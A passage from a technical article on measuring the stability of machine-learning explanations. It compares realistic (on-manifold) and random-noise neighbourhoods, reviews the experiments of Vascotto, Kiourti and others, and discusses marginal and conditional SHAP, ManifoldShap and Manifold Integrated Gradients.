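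Neither check detects a generator that produces realistic neighbours in only a few directions. One way to test for this is to subtract the original's reconstruction from each neighbour and count the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The number of neighbours must be several times the expected intrinsic dimension, since 20 neighbours cannot show more than 20 directions. β-recall measures coverage of the whole data set, and a generator could cover every type of applicant while varying each one in only two ways.

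The neighbours also have to keep the original's label and meaning. The class filter does not ensure this, because it uses the tested model's predictions. If a sentiment classifier calls both "the film was good" and "the film was bad" positive, the second sentence passes the filter. A person or an independent model has to judge whether the meaning has changed. For a generated loan applicant, nobody knows whether the loan would have been repaid, so the tester can only check rules such as the fixed tax rate.

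*TabSCM* (2026) adds a direct check on explanations. It trains one model on real rows and another of the same type on generated rows, then compares their SHAP values for the same real inputs. Close agreement suggests that the generator has preserved the relations the model uses, but it does not show that a small change to one row produces a realistic neighbour.

### The data, the generator and the tested model

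Passing these checks shows that the generator's manifold is close to the data manifold, but the region where the tested model has learned to predict well may differ from both. An image generator trained on web photographs can produce realistic pictures unlike any in a medical-scan classifier's training data. Applicants from a rare group may lie on the data manifold even though a credit model had too few examples of them to learn from. If a classifier's training included noisy copies of its images, adding random noise moves an image off the data manifold but not outside the region the classifier learned.

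A tester can look for a mismatch between the generator and the model by measuring the model's accuracy on reconstructions of held-out inputs. If accuracy is 95% on the originals and 80% on the reconstructions, the generator is removing information the model needs or adding artefacts that affect it. Explanations may change for the same reason, even if the reconstructions look realistic to people.

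## What the experiments compared and found

Few experiments have scored the same explanations with both realistic and unrealistic neighbours. In the largest, from the paper that proposed Property 4, Vascotto and colleagues report higher average stability with medoid neighbourhoods than with random noise. But their results were mixed on how well the scores predict agreement between networks. The two kinds of neighbourhood also differed in step length and in other ways unrelated to the data manifold.

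### Medoid neighbourhoods gave higher scores

The eight tables cover subjects such as census records, home-equity credit, white wine and ocean circulation. For each table, Vascotto and colleagues trained a baseline network, a larger one and a smaller one, with accuracies within five percentage points of each other. They explained predictions with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP, and generated 100 neighbours for each test point.

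They also combined the three explainers in two ways. The mean averages the signed attributions, so attributions of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 average to zero. The ensemble instead combines the explainers' rankings of features by absolute attribution. In the earlier version of the paper, it takes a weighted average of each feature's three ranks and moves a feature down the list if its attributions are close to zero or differ in sign.

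Medoid neighbourhoods gave higher average scores for the ensemble, for the mean and for each individual explainer. However, the paper gives no averages and shows the two distributions only for the ensemble on Adult, the census table, so the size of the difference on the other seven tables is unknown.

The scores varied widely between datasets, even with the same generator. With medoid neighbours, the ensemble scored at least 0.80 for 85% of the ocean points, 71% of the Adult points, 34% of the white-wine points and 1% of the mushroom points.

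### Do the scores predict agreement between networks?

Nobody knows the true stability of an explanation on real data, so Vascotto and colleagues checked their scores against whether three networks predicted the same class. They assume that different networks will usually agree where explanations are stable. A good stability score should then be higher for points where the three networks agree than where they disagree.

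They measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen agreement point has a higher stability score than a randomly chosen disagreement point. A score unrelated to agreement has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks agreement points higher has an AUC of 1.

The table gives their AUCs, averaged over the three networks. The numbers of disagreement points were calculated from percentages in the paper. The mushroom dataset is omitted because its three networks never disagreed.

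| Data set | Disagreement points | Ensemble, medoid | Ensemble, noise | Mean, medoid | Mean, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 23 of 500 | 0.571 | 0.484 | 0.485 | 0.407 |
| Cancer | 4 of 50 | 0.735 | 0.677 | 0.740 | 0.661 |
| White wine | 14 of 200 | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.593 | 0.661 |
| Adult | 101 of 1,000 | 0.702 | 0.828 | 0.670 | 0.808 |
| Bank | 56 of 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.661 | 0.388 | 0.470 |
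| HELOC | 125 of 500 | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.667 | 0.588 |
| Ocean | about 1,550 of 10,000 | 0.519 | 0.435 | 0.513 | 0.405 |

With the ensemble, medoid neighbourhoods have a higher AUC than noise on five of the seven tables. If the two were equally likely to win on each table, medoids would win on five or more 23% of the time. With the mean, medoids win on only four tables. Averaged over the seven tables, the ensemble's AUC is 0.62 with medoids and 0.60 with noise, and the mean's is 0.58 with medoids and 0.57 with noise.

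Some of the wins are also weak evidence. On the bank data, the ensemble's AUCs differ by 0.006, while the standard error of a single AUC with 56 disagreement points is roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The cancer result depends on four disagreement points. Only the ocean and Adult tables have both large differences and many disagreement points. Noise did better on Adult and medoids did better on ocean, although the medoid AUC on ocean was 0.519, barely better than chance.

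Agreement between networks is also an imperfect substitute for stability. Networks tend to disagree near class boundaries, where a softmax output bends most and gradients change quickly. A stability score could therefore get a high AUC just by reflecting how close a point is to a boundary. The predicted probability also reflects this distance and takes no extra computation, so its AUC would have been a useful baseline. Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier version of the paper, all three networks predicted the same wrong class for 17.5% of the HELOC points with scores of at least 0.80.

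### A higher score is not a more accurate one

Vascotto and colleagues plot both sets of scores only for the Adult dataset. Medoid neighbourhoods gave higher scores there, but the scores from random noise better predicted whether the networks agreed (0.828 against 0.702).

This is possible because the AUC depends only on how a score orders the points. Adding 0.1 to every score would raise the average without changing the AUC. Suppose noise gives an agreement point a score of 0.60 and a disagreement point 0.40, while medoid neighbours give them 0.80 and 0.85. Both medoid scores are higher, but they wrongly rank the disagreement point above the agreement point.

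A later experiment, in *Beyond single-model XAI* by Vascotto and colleagues, gives a more extreme example. It compares a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. With medoid neighbours, DeepLIFT's explanations of the white-wine network had an average score of 0.93, but their AUC was 0.047, meaning that in about 95% of pairs, the point on which the three models disagreed had a more stable explanation than the point on which they agreed.

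In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), three gradient-based explainers had max-sensitivity scores between 0.91 and 1.09 on 184 images, while a constant explanation has a perfect score of 0. The constant maps used as controls also had lower infidelity than the real explanations, meaning they better predicted the effects of perturbations.

So higher scores do not show that medoid neighbourhoods measure stability better. Vascotto and colleagues nevertheless use medoid neighbourhoods in their later analysis because "they produce larger robustness scores". The AUC comparison is better evidence, but neither generator clearly does better on it.

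### Noise affected a rare class more

Random noise may be a bigger problem for rare classes. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict frost in Polish municipalities from eight weather variables. They used insurance claims to label the days with frost, and only 1% of the examples were frost events. On the test set, the network's F1 score was 1.00 for the common class but 0.51 for frost.

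The researchers computed the stability of Integrated Gradients with random noise and with medoid neighbours. Using noise shifted the scores for both classes, and the shift was larger for frost. They say that noise also had a negative effect with the other explainers. They show the shift in histograms but give no averages for the noise neighbourhoods.

For the medoid neighbourhoods of frost events, they give these means and standard deviations, converted here from percentages:

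| Explainer | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.084 |
| Ensemble | 0.790 | 0.126 |
| LRP | 0.768 | 0.157 |

LRP sometimes returned zero for every feature, which may explain some of its variation. The ensemble includes LRP, so its score suffers too.

The larger shift for frost fits the idea that off-manifold inputs harm explanations, but a rare class could be more sensitive for other reasons. If the network predicts frost only in a small region, noise of a given size is more likely to move a frost event close to the decision boundary, whether or not the perturbed weather is realistic. The medoid settings may also have suited frost events poorly. Vascotto and colleagues chose settings that kept the predicted class for at least 95% of the neighbours on the validation set. If that average covered both classes, it could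 have stayed above 95% even if every frost neighbour had changed class.

Medoid neighbourhoods also pose a problem for rare classes. The validation set had about 45,000 ordinary examples and 450 frost events, so clusters of ten would give roughly 4,500 medoids. If the medoids matched the class proportions, only about 45 would be frost events. Many neighbours of frost events would then have moved towards days without frost.

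### Similar inputs as inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti and colleagues reject random noise and the training data as ways to define a neighbourhood. They object to three assumptions behind existing tests: that a model treats visually or numerically close inputs as similar, that the training data show which inputs the model treats as similar, and that small perturbations leave the model's output unchanged.

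They argue against using training data because a model may not have learned the training distribution. The data may contain errors or biases, or training may have stopped too early. Two images of the same digit may then be neighbours in the data set, but the model may treat them very differently. A low stability score would in that case reflect poor training rather than a weakness of the explainer.

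They therefore define similarity by the model's output as well as by distance. Let $F_y(x)$ be the model's raw score, or logit, for the class $y$ that it predicts for $x$. The inputs similar to $x$ are

$$S = \{\tilde x : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\; \|\tilde x - x\| \le \rho\}$$

where $\delta$ limits the change in the logit and $\rho$ limits the distance from the original. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations of inputs drawn from this set:

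$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb E\,\|e(x) - e(\tilde x)\|$$

A lower OSR means a more stable explanation.

Random noise is a poor way to sample the set $S$. It often changes the predicted class, and it puts nearly all the copies at the same distance from the original, while $S$ includes inputs at many distances. For an image with 3,072 values, uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 has a length of about 1.60, and almost every draw is within 3% of that.

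### A generator trained on copies of one image

To sample $S$, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate GAN for each image, using about 1,500 copies of that image. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

The generator's loss has three parts. One rewards images that the second network cannot distinguish from the copies, and another rewards images that keep the original's predicted class. The third depends on the drop in the logit, $\Delta = F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)$. As printed, it is $\delta - \Delta$ when $\Delta < \delta$ and zero otherwise. With $\delta = 5$ and an original logit of 12, an image with a logit of 11 has a penalty of 4, while an image with a logit of 6 has no penalty even though it lies outside $S$. This term pushes images away from the original's logit, and only the other two parts of the loss can counteract this. Even so,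 the distances that Kiourti and colleagues plot stay within $\delta$.

This generator does not sample the data manifold, because its training gives it no information about the manifold. A GAN learns how digits vary by comparing its outputs with many different digits. When every training image is the same, it imitates the training data best by returning that image every time. Any variation in the outputs comes from the logit term and from imperfect training, and neither favours directions in which real images vary. Kiourti and colleagues observe that image quality falls as the logit moves further from that of the original image.

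A similar output also doesn't imply a realistic input. For very small perturbations, keeping the logit constant rules out movement in only one direction, the gradient's. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 783 directions remain, most of them perpendicular to the data manifold.

The condition can favour unrealistic inputs over realistic ones. In the quadratic example, a step along the manifold changed the output by 0.105, and an equal step off it changed the output by 0.02. A limit of $\delta = 0.05$ would therefore reject the realistic neighbour and accept the unrealistic one, although the gradient changes more at the unrealistic one.

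A model can also give two inputs the same output for different reasons. The function $f = x_1x_2$ equals 1.1 at both (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), but its gradient is (1.1, 1) at the first point and (1, 1.1) at the second, so the ranking of the features correctly reverses. A high OSR can therefore reflect the model as well as the explainer, which Kiourti and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Explainer rankings on well and badly trained models

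Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR by checking whether it ranks explainers in the same order on good and bad models. They trained one good and one bad network on each of three image sets. The good networks reached accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST, 83.9% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on chest X-rays. The bad ones, trained for only one or two passes through the data, reached about 69%, 57% and 77%.

OSR ranked the explainers in the same order on both networks. The order changed under a sensitivity measure from Bhatt, Weller and Moura, which takes its neighbours from the training data:

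- On MNIST, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was second to the plain gradient on the accurate network but first on the inaccurate one.
- On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients was last on the accurate network and fourth on the inaccurate one.
- On the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, went from third to last.

An unchanged order is an advantage only if the correct order is the same for both networks, and it may not be. In the income and tax example, Integrated Gradients was more stable off the manifold for one linear model and along the manifold for the other, so the relative stability of two explainers in a given neighbourhood can depend on the model.

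The order could also stay the same because OSR, as defined, measures the distance between attributions without adjusting for their size. If one explainer returns attributions with a length of 10 that typically change by 5%, its OSR is about 0.5. Another whose attributions have a length of 1 and typically change by 30% has an OSR of about 0.3 and ranks as more stable. Explainers that consistently return large attributions would therefore rank low on every network. Repeating the comparison with explanations rescaled to length 1 would show how much of the ranking comes from attribution size.

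The same experiments found little overlap between the stable explainers and the faithful ones. Kiourti and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing groups of pixels and checking how well the pixels' attributions predicted the change in output. SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but the least faithful. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were among the less stable and more faithful explainers.

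### Natural and adversarial changes to medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared the effects of natural and adversarial image changes on ten explainers, using eight networks and three medical image sets. The natural changes were lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, all of which can occur when hospitals record or store images. For the adversarial changes, they searched for small perturbations that reduced the attributions of the most important pixels without changing the predicted class.

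Under attack, the same group of explainers was consistently the most stable. With natural changes, the ranking depended on how the explanations were compared. Some explainers continued to mark the same regions as important, while others better preserved the values of individual pixels. A ranking from one kind of perturbation may therefore not apply to another.

The natural changes were more realistic than the attacks, and they also were not found by searching for the most damaging change, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of realism from the effect of the search. Separating them would require a search restricted to realistic images, or random off-manifold changes of the same size.

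### Other differences between the neighbourhoods

The comparison by Vascotto and colleagues does not have this problem, since both of its generators are random. But several other differences could explain the higher medoid scores.

One factor is step length, which the 95% rule for keeping neighbours does not equalise. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proves that longer steps lower the guaranteed minimum of a different stability score. Under Gaussian noise, that minimum falls linearly from 1 with no noise to 0 as the noise increases. The actual score may fall more slowly.

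Categorical features make the perturbation lengths on Adult especially uneven. The earlier estimate was that 30% of noise neighbours and 14% of medoid neighbours have a switched category. If the Spearman correlation were 0.95 without a switch and 0.60 with one for both generators, the average score would be 0.85 for noise and 0.90 for medoids, even though direction had no effect.

Part of the change in attributions after a category switches may also be correct. For each categorical column, Vascotto and colleagues keep only the attribution for the value that applies. If noise changes a renter into an owner, they compare the original's attribution for renting with the neighbour's attribution for owning. Renting and owning are different inputs to the network, so there is little reason to expect their attributions to match.

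The medoid generator also covers fewer directions than noise. This raises its score only if explanations are less stable in the directions it misses, such as those towards the edge of the data.

The class filter adds another difference because it removes neighbours that crossed a class boundary, where explanations may change most. It can also leave very different numbers of neighbours for different points. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto and colleagues kept a neighbour only if all three models' predictions stayed the same. They report that an average of 67% of neighbours passed on HELOC and 89% on the bank data. For the one cancer patient on whom only the neural network disagreed with the other models, just 2% passed, which left two neighbours, too few for their mean to be good evidence about stability.

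Removing correlated features probably weakens the effect that Property 4 predicts, because it leaves fewer directions perpendicular to the manifold. If direction is what matters, the gap between the two scores should widen when the correlated features are kept. Vascotto and colleagues could test this by training and scoring the same networks on the full tables.

### A comparison that isolates direction

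A controlled experiment would change only the direction of the step. For each input $x$, the tester would estimate the tangent directions, draw random unit vectors $u$ along the manifold and $v$ perpendicular to it, and take steps of the same length $s$:

$$\tilde x_{\text{on}} = x + su, \qquad \tilde x_{\text{off}} = x + sv$$

The result for one input is the difference between the two average rank correlations:

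$$D(x,s) = \operatorname{mean}_u\, \rho\big(e(x), e(x+su)\big) - \operatorname{mean}_v\, \rho\big(e(x), e(x+sv)\big)$$

Property 4 predicts that $D$ is positive. Because both averages come from the same input, differences between easy and difficult inputs cancel out.

*Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections* (2026) is a precedent for fixing the length of a perturbation in advance. It tests how noise moves points in two-dimensional maps of data, and sets the noise level from a target distance in the input space. Tests of explanations should use several lengths, so that the tester can calculate how much longer an on-manifold step has to be to lower the score as much as an off-manifold step. That ratio is easier to interpret than a difference between two correlations.

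Data with a known manifold, such as the generated digits that Bordt and colleagues used, are a good starting point because errors in the estimated tangent directions would mix the on-manifold and off-manifold neighbourhoods. On curved manifolds, the tester can move each on-manifold neighbour back to the surface and then adjust its distance from the original point. For real tabular data, the tester would have to approximate the manifold with a plane fitted to nearby points and hold the categorical features fixed.

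The two neighbourhoods should also contain the same number of points and cover the same number of directions. If the manifold has four dimensions in a nine-dimensional space, the tester can choose four of the five normal directions at random for each input. Matching them matters most for worst-case scores, since more directions give more chances of finding a large change.

The main analysis should have no class filter, and every explanation should be for the class predicted for the original input, as in Martino and Tschiatschek's test. A second analysis could discard both neighbours in a pair if either changes class. A third could compare only pairs whose outputs changed by similar amounts, to address the concern raised by Kiourti and colleagues.

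For explainers that use random samples, a stability test also has to measure how much the results vary between reruns. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this for a different question, how SHAP and LIME respond when numerical features are divided into bins. It compares the two explainers on identical inputs and compares the effect of binning with each explainer's sampling noise. LIME's simple model fitted the predictions about equally well in all conditions although its attributions changed, so a constant fit does not show that an explanation is stable.

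The experiment should cover several networks trained from different random starting weights, since a model's off-manifold behaviour can depend on those weights. With 400 inputs, three step lengths, and 50 on-manifold and 50 off-manifold neighbours at each length, each network needs 120,000 explanations. At 50 gradient calls per explanation, Integrated Gradients would take six million calls per network, which is feasible for small networks on tabular data.

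Finally, the tester should check that the experiment can detect an off-manifold effect when there is one. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses models whose outputs are identical on the data but different elsewhere. One input has no influence on the output for real data, but all four gradient-based explainers tested give it a non-zero attribution when the model depends on it off the manifold. The models' slopes differ even at the data points, so their explanations differ even when the input is not perturbed.

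A stability test needs a model whose explanations change only off the manifold. For a flat manifold, the tester can add $\tfrac{c}{2}n^2$ to the model's output, where $n$ is the distance from the manifold. This term and its slope are zero on the manifold, so gradient explanations of real inputs and on-manifold neighbours stay the same. As $c$ increases, only explanations of off-manifold neighbours should change. Running the medoid generator on the same model would also test the generator, because any change in its score would mean that some of its neighbours were off the manifold.

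## Explainers that query off-manifold points themselves

Many explainers evaluate the model at inputs other than the one they are explaining. These inputs can lie off the data manifold even when the tester keeps every neighbour on it, so a test with realistic neighbours can still measure the model's off-manifold behaviour.

### Where the extra inputs come from

For text, LIME makes samples by deleting random words, so "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad", an example from *LIME-LLM*. For tabular data, it draws replacement values from the whole data set. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, point out that LIME weights these samples by how many features it left unchanged. This weighting does not ensure that samples closer to the input get more weight.

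SHAP has to estimate what the model would output if some features were absent, but most models need a value for every feature. It usually fills in the missing values from other data points. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and SHAP explains the point (1, 0) using (0, 1) as the other data point. It evaluates the model at (1, 1), which is a distance of 0.41 outside the circle, and at (0, 0), which is a distance of 1 inside it.

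The points on Integrated Gradients' straight path from a black baseline to a photograph are darkened copies of the photograph. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) objects that this scales all pixels by the same factor, as if they were independent. The path can leave a curved manifold even when the baseline is realistic, just as a step towards a medoid can.

The gradient and LRP evaluate the model only at the input itself, and DeepLIFT adds one reference input. But even a gradient computed at a point on the manifold includes the undetermined slopes perpendicular to the manifold.

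### Inner and outer sampling

A low stability score can have different causes depending on whether the tester's neighbours (the outer samples) and the explainer's own queries (the inner samples) lie on or off the manifold.

| Outer samples | Inner samples | What can cause a low score |
|---|---|---|
| On-manifold | On-manifold | The model's behaviour changes quickly across realistic inputs, or the explainer is noisy |
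| On-manifold | Off-manifold | The same causes, or erratic model behaviour at the explainer's queries |
| Off-manifold | On-manifold | The model behaves erratically at the neighbours, or the explainer cannot find realistic queries that match them |
| Off-manifold | Off-manifold | Erratic model behaviour at the neighbours, at the queries or at both |

A small example shows how inner samples can make an explanation unstable when the neighbours are realistic. Suppose two features are always equal in real data, and the model is

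$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

On real data the second term is zero, so the output is simply $x_1$. If SHAP fills in absent features from the data point (0, 0), it needs these outputs:

| Input | Only feature 1 present | Only feature 2 present | Both present | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.1 | (1.35, −0.25) |

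The step from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) stays on the manifold and raises the output by 0.1, but the attributions change by 0.43 because the explainer queries (1.1, 0), an input that never occurs in the data. The gradient is (1, 0) at both points. Integrated Gradients changes only from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), because its path from (0, 0) stays on the manifold.

The explainers that Vascotto and colleagues compared differ in the same way. Integrated Gradients may have evaluated the model at off-manifold points along its path even with medoid neighbours, whereas LRP evaluated it only at the neighbours themselves.

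### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Whether SHAP's inner samples are realistic depends on its value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are present. Let $S$ be the set of present features and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones. The two main choices are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

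The marginal function, which many papers call interventional, draws the absent features from the whole data set, while the conditional function draws them only from cases that match the present features. If an applicant earns 50 and the tax is absent, the marginal function averages over everyone's tax, and the conditional function averages only over the tax of people who earn 50. The two agree when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for tree models, use marginal values by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

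Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, compare them on a simple case. Two features have standard normal distributions and a correlation of 0.85, and the model outputs $x_1$, ignoring $x_2$. With marginal values, feature 2 gets nothing. With conditional values, knowing only $x_2$ gives an expected output of $0.85x_2$, because the two features tend to move together. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives feature 2 half of that:

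| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | At the point (0.6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $x_1$ | $0$ | (0.6, 0) |
| Conditional | $x_1 - 0.425x_2$ | $0.425x_2$ | (0.175, 0.425) |

At the point (0.6, 1), the feature that the model ignores ranks first. This happens whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $0.85x_2$, which is true of $\arcsin(0.85)/\pi \approx 32\%$ of the data. Taufiq and colleagues found this ranking for more than 30% of 500 simulated points.

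The choice of value function can also create or remove the difference that Property 4 predicts. When both features rise equally in a step of length 1, as they tend to do in the data, the marginal attributions move by a Euclidean distance of 0.71 and the conditional ones by 0.51. When one feature rises and the other falls, against the correlation, the marginal attributions again move by 0.71, but the conditional ones move by 1.05. Conditional attributions are therefore about twice as stable along the correlation as against it, although the model is linear and behaves the same everywhere.

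### The case for each

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue for conditional values. Their main objection is that marginal values depend on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in training, and those outputs may be meaningless.

One experiment used synthetic data with 20 features. In normal points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five highest. The outlier detector was 100% accurate, but marginal explanations of it were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal method fails because it fills in features from points with the other hidden value, which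 creates new outliers.

In another experiment, they trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values remained similar. A marginal analysis could therefore make the fine-tuned network look unbiased even though it treats men and women almost exactly as before.

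In contrast, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the value function should capture the effect of setting the present features to given values, not of observing those values. Observing a value also gives information about the other features. To break the correlation between income and tax, for example, a tester can enter a tax of 25 for an applicant who earns 50. The applicant's income does not change, so the new output shows how the model responds to the tax field.

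By this standard, the zero for sex in the census experiment could be correct, because the fine-tuned network may get the same information from other features. Marginal values show which inputs the model responds to, whereas conditional values show which features carry information about its output. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

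The income and tax models illustrate the drawbacks of each choice. Suppose the average applicant earns 40 and pays 16 in tax, and we explain the prediction for an applicant who earns 50 and pays 20.

| Weights on income and tax | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
| (0.6, 1) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |

The two models give the same output for every real applicant, and their conditional values are also the same. But the conditional values give tax half the credit even in the model that does not use it. The marginal values correctly describe both formulas, including a difference between them that could not be detected from any real applicant.

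Conditional values are also harder to compute, because the explainer has to learn how the features depend on each other. Frye and colleagues tried a generative model and a second network that predicts the tested model's output from the present features alone. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.0448 for marginal sampling, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for the second network. Such errors could vary between an input and its neighbours, which would lower the stability score.

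Conditional values do not solve every problem with correlated features either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two such features have equal causal effects, equally good models can yield opposite rankings of them under either value function. A stability test on a single model would not detect this disagreement.

Realistic inputs may not make an explanation clearer. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version of SHAP that draws each absent feature independently, which produces even more impossible inputs than the marginal function does.

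### ManifoldShap

Blöbaum and Minorics, who had argued for marginal values with Janzing, later worked with Taufiq on a compromise. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets features in the same way as the marginal function but discards queries that fall outside a chosen region $Z$ around the data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big]$$

In practice, a classifier or a density estimate determines which queries are inside $Z$. Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on the two correlated features, using a region that contained 99.9% of the data. They also made a second model by adding $5x_2$ to the output outside that region. Feature 2 has no effect inside the region in either model. The table shows how often each method ranked it first.

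| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

A smaller region protects better against off-manifold changes to the model, but it also discards more of the queries that separate correlated features. One test on criminal-justice records used a classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. Marginal and conditional values both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap never ranked an irrelevant column first, and it ranked race first for most defendants.

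These experiments changed the model and kept the input fixed, so they do not measure stability in the sense of Property 4. The cut-off at the edge of $Z$ could make ManifoldShap less stable. If only five of 100 queries are inside $Z$, a slight change in the input can push one of them out and shift the average noticeably. ManifoldShap also requires the explained input to be inside $Z$, so a tester cannot use it on neighbours that random noise has moved outside.

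### Neighbourhood SHAP

Neighbourhood SHAP, by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, keeps the marginal approach but gives more weight to data points close to the input. If $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th data point and $D_i$ is its distance from the input on the absent features, then

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f\big(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}$$

On the unit circle, filling in features of (1, 0) from a point 0.1 radians away gives queries about 0.005 off the circle, compared with 0.41 and 1 in the earlier example, which used a point a quarter of the way round. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the queries from real data, and the classifiers did significantly worse when the bandwidth $\sigma$ was small.

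A small bandwidth also changes what the attributions measure. On an unusually hot day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution for the number of bicycle rentals, because people generally rent more bicycles in warm weather. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative attribution, because among similarly hot days, higher temperatures went with slightly fewer rentals.

The effect on stability is uncertain. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that small bandwidths make attributions more variable where data are sparse, because only a few points then have much weight. Reducing the bandwidth also shrinks all attributions towards zero, which would automatically improve the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity. A fair comparison would need rescaled attributions or a rank correlation.

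Their other method, Smoothed SHAP, averages the SHAP values of nearby points. They prove a Lipschitz bound for it that tightens as the bandwidth grows. Averaging makes the explanation more stable but doesn't make the queries more realistic, because each averaged explanation can still use off-manifold inputs. The averaged result also describes the model's behaviour at the input itself less closely.

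Making LIME's samples more realistic has had mixed effects on its stability. *ITL-LIME* (Raza and Wang, 2025) reports that using real data points from a related data set greatly improved stability when data were scarce. But *Inpainting Insights* found that ordinary LIME was slightly more consistent across ten runs on the same image than a version that filled in removed regions realistically (0.889 versus 0.852, where 1 is complete agreement).

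### A curved path for Integrated Gradients

Zaher and colleagues replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with one that follows the manifold. They train a VAE on the images, find the shortest path on the decoder's surface between the baseline and the input, and add up the classifier's gradients along it. Since a VAE normally cannot reproduce a plain black or white baseline, they add such images to its training data.

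This is the largest measured improvement in stability among these remedies. Lower values are better in both columns for each data set.

| Method | Pets: max-sensitivity | Pets: infidelity | Flowers: max-sensitivity | Flowers: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Average over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

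The curved path may not explain all of the improvement. Passing an image through a VAE removes some of the noise, so the reconstructions at the ends of the paths may differ less than the original and perturbed images do. Applying ordinary Integrated Gradients to the same reconstructions would show how much this matters. The choice of classifiers also favoured the new method, because Zaher and colleagues trained them on VAE reconstructions, which are similar to the images along the curved path.

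They also searched for small image changes that would make the explanation resemble that of a different image. On the pet photographs, the similarity between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.36 to 0.48 for Integrated Gradients and 0.86 to 0.91 for the manifold version. But they designed the attack against the straight path that Integrated Gradients uses, and an attack on the manifold version's curved path might lower its similarity further.

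### Projecting gradients onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues keep the queries unchanged and then remove the part of the explanation that is perpendicular to the data manifold. To test this, they trained networks whose outputs nearly matched those of the originals but whose explanations showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Removing the perpendicular part made the explanations of the original and manipulated networks look similar again.

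They did not test slightly changed inputs, but the earlier quadratic model shows what to expect. There, a step of length $s$ changes the gradient by $(as, bs)$ along the manifold and by $(bs, cs)$ off it. Projection keeps only the first number in each pair:

$$\text{along: } |a|s \qquad\qquad \text{off: } |b|s$$

The coefficient $c$ no longer matters. An on-manifold test of the projected gradient depends only on $a$, the one coefficient that the data determine, while an off-manifold test still depends on $b$. Property 4 therefore holds for projected gradients in this model when $|b| > |a|$.

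On a curved manifold, projection can make an explanation more or less stable. In the earlier circle example, the gradient always points outwards, so projection reduces it to zero and removes the instability. But if the model's output is the vertical coordinate, the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere, and projection makes this constant explanation vary. A step of 0.1 around the circle from (1, 0) changes the projected explanation by about 0.1, because the tangent direction turns.

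### The case for perpendicular perturbations

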